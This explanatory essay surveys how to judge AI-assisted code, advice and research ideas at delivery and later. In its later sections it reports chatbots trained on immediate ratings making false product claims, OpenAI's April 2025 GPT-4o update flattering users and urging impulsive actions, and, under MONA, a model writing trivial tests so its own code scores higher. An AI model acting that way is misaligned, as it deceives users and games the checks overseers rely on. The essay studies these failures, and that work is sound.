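Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI assistant produces good software modules. At delivery, it asks the authors whether each module does what they wanted. Six months later, it asks the maintainers whether each module is easy to change. The treatment effect is the percentage of AI-assisted modules that get a "yes" minus the percentage of other modules that do. The effect is +10 points at delivery and −10 points after six months, which looks like a sign reversal. The table shows two invented situations, each of which would produce these figures.

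| Who answers, and what they are asked | Situation 1: at delivery | Situation 1: six months | Situation 2: at delivery | Situation 2: six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors: does it do what you wanted? | **+10** | +8 | **+10** | −9 |
| Maintainers: is it easy to change? | −9 | **−10** | +9 | **−10** |

The company has collected only the figures in bold. It has to compare figures within a row to find the effect of the delay. In situation 1, the authors' answers shift by 2 points over six months and the maintainers' by 1, so the delay has almost no effect. The maintainers would have objected on the first day if anyone had asked them. In situation 2, each row falls by 19 points, and the modules did get worse relative to the others.

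In situation 1, the company can add maintainers to its review at delivery and get the warning without waiting. In situation 2, a review at delivery would not help, so the company needs late measurements or a reliable forecast. It can often fill in the missing figures afterwards, because software teams normally keep old versions of their code. Maintainers who did not work on the modules could judge them as they stood at delivery, ideally without knowing what happened later.

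One well-known reversal, at YouTube, compares two different measures, so it is not evidence that any single effect changed sign. Cunningham and colleagues note that when YouTube switched in 2012 from maximizing clicks to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time, it reported a short-term drop in clicks and a long-term increase in the share of users who stayed. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos is better evidence, because both figures are for watch time. The Facebook quality experiment falls between these two. It followed one random group, but the only published late result is that activity was lower, with no figure for the posts shown.

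It is hard to keep the same people in the comparison. Goli and colleagues found that each extra ad per hour reduced total listening by about 2.1%, and roughly 40% of that decline came from people who did not listen at all in the final month. A study of the remaining listeners would have missed at least this part. An evaluator who returns to a software project after a year and inspects only the modules still in use makes the same error. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn of a related problem in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, which is losing track of people. Many websites recognize visitors by cookies, small files stored in the browser, and someone who deletes them may be counted as a new user on returning.

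To show whether an effect fades with continued use, an experiment also has to keep the treatment going. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that in an experiment on personalized podcast recommendations at Spotify, large effects shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended and Spotify stopped treating the two groups differently. This suggests that the recommendations left no lasting habit, but it doesn't show whether their effect would have faded if they had continued.

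Finally, two dates can differ in season, competing products and other changes to the same product. Hohnhold and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing people with different histories on the same day. In one design, they run an ordinary A/B test for some months and then give both groups the same version. Any difference that remains must come from what the groups experienced earlier. Kohavi and colleagues saw such an after-effect at Bing, where some users who had a very bad experience because of a bug had still not fully returned to their earlier behaviour more than three months later.

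Hohnhold and colleagues also describe a design that gives results while the test is still running. Each day, they show the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old one, and compare them with people who have had the new version all along. A company could do the same with an AI assistant by comparing randomly chosen employees who have used it for six months with others who receive it that day, using the same version and similar tasks. The difference would show how six months of use had changed the results people get with the assistant, but not how well their work from six months earlier had held up.

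## Judging AI-written code from first tests to later maintenance

Code is easier to track over time than most other AI-assisted work because software teams keep it in a *repository*, which stores every version with the date and author of each change. A researcher can pick a line written last year and find out what happened to it. Researchers have checked AI-written code at several points, from the first test run to when someone else has to extend it.

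### From passing tests to passing review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses tests to score AI agents' fixes for 500 real problems from open-source projects. In March 2026, METR compared these scores with the judgement of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, and used the reviews of the 31 failed patches to check this assumption. Those patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers' reviews showed that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them.

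The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written a patch. They approved only 68% of the 47 human patches in the set, all of which the projects had previously merged, so a rejection is a noisy signal. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. Approval was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged its patch on about 23%, or a third after the adjustment.

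Some of the rejections concerned style or project standards. In others, the patch had passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the problem.

As in the software modules example, the judge and the delay both change here, so the gap does not show that the code got worse with time. The gap probably overstates the problem in everyday use, because each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the faults, and newer models may also do better. The merges were hypothetical, so nobody knows whether the rejected patches would have caused more trouble later than the approved ones.

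### The months after a project adopts a tool

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed whole projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor users can store its settings in their repository, and the date of the first settings file shows roughly when a project adopted it. The researchers found 806 such repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched them with 1,380 similar ones without a settings file. They measured both groups every month from January 2024 to August 2025.

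Nobody assigned Cursor at random, and projects that try new tools may already be growing faster than others. *Difference-in-differences* deals with part of this problem by comparing changes instead of levels:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before).

Suppose the adopters go from 1,000 to 1,800 new lines a month while the others go from 900 to 1,100. The adopters gained 800 lines and the others gained 200, so the estimated effect is 600 lines a month. The subtraction removes constant differences between the groups and anything that affected both equally, such as a holiday season. The estimate depends on the assumption of *parallel trends*, which here means that the adopters would also have gained 200 lines without Cursor. No data can prove this, but we can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before adoption. In this study, they showed no significant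 divergence.

Because the projects adopted Cursor in different months, He and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the method. They fitted a model to all the months without Cursor and used it to predict what each adopter would have done without the tool:

predicted outcome = the project's usual level + the general level that month + adjustments for size, age and activity.

The average of actual minus predicted outcomes, taken separately for each month after adoption, estimates the effect trajectory τ(*d*), with *d* counted from adoption.

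Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, adopters added about 29% more lines, with no significant change in the number of *commits*, the individual changes developers record. The researchers also used a program that scans code for known kinds of fault without running it. Warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

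Warnings and complexity are signs of *technical debt*, which *Debt Behind the AI Boom* defines as design or implementation choices that put short-term speed ahead of long-term quality. The extra work on each later change resembles interest on a loan. He and colleagues therefore tested whether the debt had slowed the projects down. A simple correlation would not answer this, because a burst of work can raise output and complexity together. They used each project's complexity two and three months earlier to predict its current complexity, and related only the predicted part to the lines added in the following month. With the size of the codebase and other factors held constant, their estimate amounts to

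lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.72).

In this model, doubling a project's complexity would cut the next month's output by 39%. The observed 42% increase in complexity would cut it by about 22%, since 1.42^(−0.72) is 0.78. Adopting Cursor multiplies output by about 2.8, so complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain.

The estimated feedback is therefore large enough to worry a project manager but much too weak to explain why the gain vanished in two months. The researchers also doubt that it is the whole explanation, and suggest that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which fits this account, although people may edit settings more when they are busy. If developers did abandon the tool, the short-lived gain is weak evidence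 of what happens to those who keep using it.

Most of the increase in warnings came from the projects having more code. After accounting for that growth, He and colleagues found no significant effect on warnings but an increase of about 9% in complexity. Their figures describe a whole project in a given month, including code written that month, so they don't show how any one piece of work aged. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, and a company with compulsory code review might see a different pattern. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results show the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, rather than the effect of using AI instead of none.

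### How long the code lasts

GitClear, a company that analyses software development, published an influential analysis of about 153 million lines of code changed from 2020 to 2023. It reported that *churn*, the share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them, was rising as AI assistants spread. The trend cannot establish that AI caused the rise, because much else about software development changed over those years.

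In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the idea behind the claim, which they call the disposable code hypothesis, by comparing code from AI agents with human code in the same repositories. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories and recorded when somebody first changed or deleted each line. Lines still untouched at the end of 2025 are censored, meaning that only their minimum lifetime is known.

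Their main result is a *hazard ratio*. The *hazard* on a given day is the chance that a line which has survived until then will be changed that day, and the hazard ratio is

HR = hazard for agent lines / hazard for human lines.

If 1,000 lines of each kind are still untouched and developers change 10 of the human lines and 8 of the agent lines the next day, the ratio for that day is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer. If the ratio stays constant, the shares of surviving lines are related by

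agent share = (human share)^HR.

With a ratio of 0.83, for example, 65% of agent lines would survive over a period in which 60% of human lines did.

The ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) when every pull request had equal weight, and 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) when every line had equal weight. The second result is compatible with agent code either lasting longer than human code or being replaced sooner.

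Rahman and colleagues show why the weighting matters with an invented repository of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, and nobody changes them. Developers changed 91% of the code if we count lines, but only 1% if we weight every pull request equally. The real data are also lopsided, with one pull request contributing 42% of all the lines from Devin, an autonomous coding agent. A maintainer deciding how closely to check the next pull request needs the equal weighting, because it describes a typical contribution. Someone estimating the total amount of rewriting needs to count lines, but the study doesn't settle how much code was rewritten by that measure.

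The difference also took time to appear. With pull requests weighted equally, the ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then to day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. Agent and human code were therefore changed at about the same rate within GitClear's two-week window, and the later figures show no sign of delayed damage.

It is less certain that agent code lasts longer. The advantage came mainly from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Their pull requests were typically merged in June 2025 and human ones in April, so the code's survival was measured over different months. In a comparison limited to code merged in the same repository and month, the ratio for these tools was 0.96, but few months had both kinds of code, and the interval was wide.

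Code that lasts is not necessarily good either, since people may leave it alone because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it. Rahman and colleagues looked for hidden defects by classifying later commits by the words in their messages. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed human code, but the difference is small and the measure is rough. They also cite a result less favourable to agents from Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), who found that a fix followed within 30 days for 3.68% of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.34% of the others.

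*Debt Behind the AI Boom* tracks faults in AI-written code rather than lines. It scanned the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits and found 484,366 new faults. About nine in ten were *code smells*, patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Of the 464,900 faults the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository.

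That percentage has no single horizon, because more than half of the tracked faults were less than three months old. Splitting them by age gives a puzzling result:

| Age of the fault | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If developers removed faults at a steady rate, older faults would be less likely to remain than newer ones. Developers may instead remove most faults within weeks and leave the rest. Or the older faults may come from different projects and tools, so that the age groups are not comparable. The method also counts a fault as gone when someone deletes or rewrites the whole file, and it classified about 15% of cases wrongly in a manual check.

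The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have left fewer faults. The AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a slight improvement, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

The two studies can lead to opposite judgments of the same line of code. If an agent writes a line with a minor fault and nobody changes it for a year, the line counts as evidence against the disposable code hypothesis in one study and as persistent debt in the other.

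### Giving the code to another developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied maintenance by building it into an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and others without one. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received a randomly assigned solution from the first phase and extended it without AI. The time they needed is a direct measure of how easy the code was to change.

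In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with AI. The researchers gave AI assistants to people who already preferred working with them, so this comparison was not randomized. In the second phase, the median was 136 minutes for developers who extended AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for those who extended code written without AI. Chance could easily produce a difference this large (*p* = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. The researchers also found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code.

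This result should ease worries that AI-assisted code is hard to take over, but it does not show that the two kinds of code are equally easy to change. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 developers in the second phase but got 75, which left them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, and many of their times are estimates from memory. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so uneven drop-out could also have distorted the comparison.

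Randomization in the second phase made the groups of new developers comparable, but it did not do this for the developers who wrote the original code. The group without AI included more advanced Java developers, which the researchers adjusted for in part of their analysis. The study also dates from late 2024, before agents that carry out whole tasks became common, and developers extended each solution only once.

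The design is still worth copying because a handover experiment can produce a maintenance result within weeks, measured in hours of work. The team that had to choose between tools A and B for its scripts could use that figure directly to estimate upkeep.

### Extending the same code repeatedly

Poor design choices may not matter after only one extension. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build 36 programs over a total of 196 stages. One program searches source code. It starts with Python files only, then has to support JavaScript and C++, and later gains new kinds of search and three more languages. At each stage, the agent starts a new session and has to build on its own earlier code. The agent never sees the tests, which at each stage include all those from earlier stages.

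The benchmark measures how far complexity has piled up in a few functions, the named blocks into which programmers divide code. It starts from *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch. Each function then has a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code).

*Erosion* is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The table shows erosion for an invented program with three functions. An agent has to add a feature and can either put it in the existing search function or write a new function.

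| Function | Before | Feature added to the search function | Feature in a new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read input | 3 × √16 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Search | 8 × √25 = 40 | 14 × √49 = 98 | 40 |
| Print results | 2 × √9 = 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New function | – | – | 6 × √25 = 30 |
| Total mass | 58 | 116 | 88 |
| Erosion | 0% | 98/116 = 84% | 0% |

Both designs may pass all the tests, but the next developer would probably prefer the second. The example also shows a weakness of the measure, which is that it can jump after a modest change to a small program. Erosion went from 0% to 84% because one function crossed the threshold.

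None of the 15 models tested passed every test at every stage of any program. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is demanding because an early mistake can make every later stage fail. When only the tests of each stage's main functions counted, GPT 5.5 succeeded 66.8% of the time. The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page also ranks GPT 5.5 first, with 14.3%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't show the limit of what agents can do now.

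Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human-maintained Python repositories, where average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human repositories. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code, measured by the share of lines that were duplicated or matched one of 137 wasteful patterns.

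The comparison with human code is inexact. The agents wrote new programs in at most eight stages, while the human projects had long histories and often many contributors. Each step in the agents' runs adds a feature, but a step in the human histories is the gap between two sampled commits. The researchers also wrote the 137 patterns with agents' bad habits in mind, which may inflate the difference in verbosity.

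The prompt also mattered a great deal. The standard prompt asked only for a working solution. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 which bad patterns to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But the share of stages at which it passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models, such prompts mostly improved the initial code without slowing its later decline. A team using this prompt would have to decide whether cleaner code was worth passing all the tests less often.

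The benchmark does not show how much the erosion itself harms later work. The agents' success on main functions fell as the programs grew, but larger programs are harder to extend even when their design is good. An experimenter could separate the effects of erosion and size by asking agents to add the same feature to an eroded copy and a cleaned-up copy of one program.

### Matching the measure to the decision

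Later measures of AI-written code give mixed results. Cursor adopters' code accumulated warnings and became more complex, and agents' code deteriorated as they extended it. But agent code was not replaced sooner than human code, and developers who took over AI-assisted code were not reliably slower.

These findings can all be true, partly because some measures count the total burden and others take an average. If a project doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 lines and keeps one warning per 100 lines, its warnings double but its quality per line stays the same. In an extreme example from Borg and colleagues' first phase, a developer who pushed the AI as far as possible submitted 10,788 added lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. About 90% of the addition was comments, tests and a large library. The application still received the second-highest maintainability score in that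 phase, because the score is an average over the code and has no penalty for size. Whether the extra code is a burden depends on whether anyone needs it and will have to maintain it.

An evaluator should therefore choose the measure that bears most directly on the decision:

| Decision | Suitable measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to merge a patch | Tests and a maintainer's review at delivery | METR | How the code ages |
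| Whether a project should keep a tool | Monthly output, warnings and complexity, compared with similar projects | He and colleagues | Hours spent on upkeep |
| How closely to review agents' pull requests | Time until someone changes the code, with pull requests weighted equally | Rahman and colleagues | Why code stays unchanged |
| How much clean-up to schedule | Number, type and age of remaining faults | *Debt Behind the AI Boom* | Whether human code would have fewer |
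| Whether another team can take over | Time a new developer needs for the next change | Borg and colleagues | The effect of many changes in a row |
| Whether an agent can keep extending its own code | Hidden tests and complexity after every extension | Orlanski and colleagues | Human review and clean-up between extensions |

A team choosing a tool that will produce code for years would learn the most from comparing the hours people spend on later changes with the hours spent in a holdout without the tool. None of these studies measures that over a long period. Until one does, a team can use a handover test to estimate how long a typical change takes, and count the code it will have to maintain to help estimate how many changes to expect.

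## Judging answers, advice and research ideas before and after they are used

Code comes with tests, and a repository records what happens to it later. An answer to a question usually has neither, so the early measure tends to be an opinion, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of five. Someone who rates a restaurant recommendation before the meal is predicting how the meal will go, based partly on the recommendation itself. An answer that sounds good can therefore get a higher rating, whether or not it turns out to be useful.

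### How an answer can raise its own rating

The problem gets worse when developers train on such ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher on that model. If people prefer answers that make them too optimistic, the chatbot learns to give such answers.

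Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two definitions. Let *s* be the state of the world, such as which of a shop's televisions have 8K resolution, and let *z* be the user's state of mind after talking to the chatbot. *U*(*s*, *z*) is the benefit the user can expect from acting on *z* when the facts are *s*. Then

foresight value = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs *b*(*s* | *z*)

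hindsight value = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from a world model *P*(*s* | *w*).

A *world model* is a system that predicts outcomes, and *w* is the information it has, which excludes the conversation. The conversation affects what the user does in both lines, but it affects how likely each outcome seems only in the foresight value.

Suppose a shopper who needs an 8K television asks a chatbot for advice, and none of the televisions in the shop has 8K. Liang and colleagues' scoring gives 1 for buying the cheapest television with 8K, −1 for buying one without it, and 0 for buying nothing. After a truthful answer, the shopper buys nothing and the value is 0. After a false answer that the cheapest television has 8K, the shopper may be 90% sure that it does and expect a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. A shopper who rates the answer on the spot would therefore rate the false one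 higher, although the purchase is worth −1.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

To test whether this happens with real people, Liang and colleagues trained one version of a small model, Llama 3 8B, on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. They spread 200 participants across 10 shopping scenarios and randomly assigned each person to one version. Each participant needed a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about a product's features only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second, hindsight rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and these choices were used to measure a regret rate.

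| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The hindsight chatbot was far better on every later measure, but an evaluator who used only the immediate ratings would have called the two chatbots equal, since a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

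Liang and colleagues found that users of the hindsight chatbot who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases, but found no significant relation between ratings and purchase quality among users of the other chatbot. Evidence that ratings predict outcomes for one system may therefore not apply to another, especially one trained to raise those ratings.

However, the delay itself explains little here, because the participants gave both ratings in one sitting and the buyers learned a fact in between. Anyone with the shop's product list could have caught the false claims at delivery. Checking for such errors is quicker than waiting, but waiting is necessary when nobody yet knows the facts, as when a chatbot advises someone to take a job.

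### Simulating the outcome

Liang and colleagues used no human feedback in training, because letting people live through the consequences of thousands of bad answers would be slow and sometimes harmful. Instead, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the user, predicted the outcome and gave the rating.

A simulator can be quite inaccurate and still useful, as long as it ranks the answers correctly. In the television example, suppose the world model puts the chance that the set has 8K at *p*. It then values the purchase at *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. If *p* is 30%, this is −0.4, which is a poor estimate of the true value of −1 but still ranks the truthful answer higher. The chatbot can't change *p* by sounding more confident. If *p* is 60%, the false claim gets a reward of 0.2, so training reinforces it. A consistent error is more dangerous, because a chatbot could learn to recommend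 whatever the simulator overrates.

Liang and colleagues also tested a weaker simulator. In one set-up, training a Llama 2 7B chatbot on immediate feedback gave a true utility of −0.71. Training it on simulated hindsight instead raised this to 0.18 with the larger model as the simulator, and to 0.12 with the chatbot's own model as the simulator.

They also prove a limit on how much a simulation can miss by stopping early. The proof assumes that the benefit in each period lies within a fixed range and that each period counts γ times as much as the one before. If the simulation stops after period *N*, the later periods can account for at most γ^(*N* + 1) of the largest possible difference between two chatbots. With γ = 0.9 per month, this limit is 25% after one year and 7% after two. It is a worst case, and it assumes that the simulated outcomes are correct.

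Evaluators can also judge AI work against outcomes that have already happened. *ReLiveGym* (2026) tests AI agents on replayed weeks of real events. After each replayed day, one of its methods gives the agent a note of what it committed to, what happened, and statistics such as its number of false alarms. Replaying past events suits forecasts and warnings better than personal advice, because a record can't show what a person would have done with different advice.

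Liang and colleagues experimented with small models, and much stronger ones have since come out. Nobody appears to have published a replication with a large commercial chatbot, so the size of the benefit for those systems is unknown. The closest evidence that they have the underlying problem comes from a failed product update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and it completed the release the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were geared toward pleasing users at the expense of honesty or helpfulness. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

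OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the GPT‑4o update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

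Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. No evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the users' positive signals over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

Testers noticed a problem before the launch, and OpenAI confirmed it within three days, so nobody had to wait for a late outcome to find it. OpenAI's first explanation nevertheless treats the case as a clash between early and late results. A longer A/B test that tracked the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might well have kept looking good. The company lacked an early test for this fault, and it promised to add one. It also said that it would now block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even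 if the A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The company also looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, but they still measure use, which can mislead, as in the example of the party guest who keeps eating potato chips. People may also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. None of the three posts explains how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction or what happened when it trained on that measure.

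### Asking again after people have acted

Developers could also ask the same people to rate a conversation twice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected their two-day ratings this way, using a browser extension they built called BITE. When someone uses a chatbot, BITE sorts the conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, and asks for a rating. It then searches the person's Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation. If it finds one, it shows the old conversation and asks for another rating. It also asks whether the person will share their browsing history from the time in between, which stays on their computer unless they agree.

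This trigger avoids asking at arbitrary times, but it is crude. BITE divides the number of words that the email and the conversation share by the number of distinct words across both, and requires a result above 0.5. Two texts with 100 distinct words each would have to share at least 67 words. Many relevant emails will probably fail that test, and one that passes doesn't prove that the person followed the advice.

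In a two-week trial with eight participants, BITE captured 182 conversations, of which 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust fell in 32 of these and rose in eight. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report *p* = 0.045 for the change in trust, the only *p*-value below 0.05 among the five dimensions tested. The change would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing five dimensions at once. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations. The trial shows that the method can work, but it is far too small to establish that trust in AI answers generally falls after use.

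The participants' reasons are more informative. One had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another read several papers after discussing a school project with the chatbot and raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy. A third became more critical of the chatbot's affirming manner because of the study's repeated questions about it. Asking repeatedly can therefore change users' ratings. An evaluator could check for this by asking a random half of users for ratings only at the later date.

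A hindsight rating also depends on people finding out that something went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that a classifier flagged because they might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted against their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. But users who came to believe a false story, and in some cases ended relationships over it, still gave above-average ratings. Most of them never realized anything was wrong, so asking them again two days later would probably not have helped.

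Ratings after regretted actions are low partly because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify those cases. The raw thumbs ratings may also exaggerate the danger for training. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among candidate answers to 360 test prompts, the share of disempowering answers did not change much. They still recommend training methods that take users' long-term outcomes into account, but they don't test one.

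### Measuring what happened to the person

Researchers can measure how users' lives go instead of relying on their opinions of an answer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

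Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies. The advice temporarily lowered well-being, but Luettgau and colleagues found no difference from the control group at the follow-up. An evaluator who measured well-being only on the first day would have missed that the harm was temporary, and counting how many people followed the advice would have made it look like a success.

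The late result has limits too. General well-being is a broad measure, so useful advice about a sore knee might not change it. Each person had only one conversation, so the trial can't show the effects of regular use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closer to addressing those effects.

This 2026 study randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The study's title refers to an effect on how people deal with one another, which no rating of a chatbot's answers would measure.

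### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A research idea is also hard to judge before anyone has used it. An earlier study found that expert reviewers rated ideas from an LLM above ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether this advantage remained after people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 experts one idea about prompting language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of the ideas, and human researchers produced the other 19. The experts spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results.

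| Average score (1 to 10) | AI, idea only | Human, idea only | AI, after execution | Human, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and by 0.63 for human ones. Between the two rounds, the reviewers changed, and so did the material, from a proposal to a paper and its code. But these changes affected both kinds of idea, so they do not easily explain why the score for AI ideas fell by 1.35 points more, a statistically significant difference.

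It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead after execution than that the human ideas were better. The AI ideas went from 0.79 points ahead to 0.56 behind, but the final gap is not significant on any measure when each idea has one average score. It is significant on most measures when every review counts as a separate data point, although reviews of the same project are not independent.

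Si and colleagues checked whether the experts' changes to the plans explained the result. In six AI ideas, the experts had replaced human evaluation with cheaper automatic scoring, but leaving those six out did not alter the main result. Judging by the reviewers' comments, a better explanation is that reviewers of a bare idea often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

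Part of this problem may be fixable at delivery. Suppose an idea deserves an 8 if it works and a 3 if it does not, and has a 30% chance of working. Its expected score is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8. Asking reviewers for both scores and the chance of success separately would at least reveal that assumption. They may not estimate the chance well, though, because the scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases.

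More recent work also suggests that text alone is a poor guide to quality. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. The untested versions were not necessarily worse, but nobody had evidence that they worked.

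### The case against training on outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that training an AI system on later judgements can be dangerous when the system takes several actions in a row, even if those judgements are better informed. The system may learn *multi-step reward hacking*, in which early actions set up a high reward later in a way its developers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize the rewards from that point on:

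*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses it to maximize only

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer can see the point of.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple to catch mistakes. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 point, and that the code then earns 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1 against the trivial ones. Ordinary training, with γ = 1, counts both rewards when reinforcing the choice of tests, so it favours trivial tests, which total 2 points rather than 1.6. MONA counts only the 1 point for the tests themselves, so the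 model has no reason to make them trivial. In the experiment, the model with ordinary training earned more reward, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

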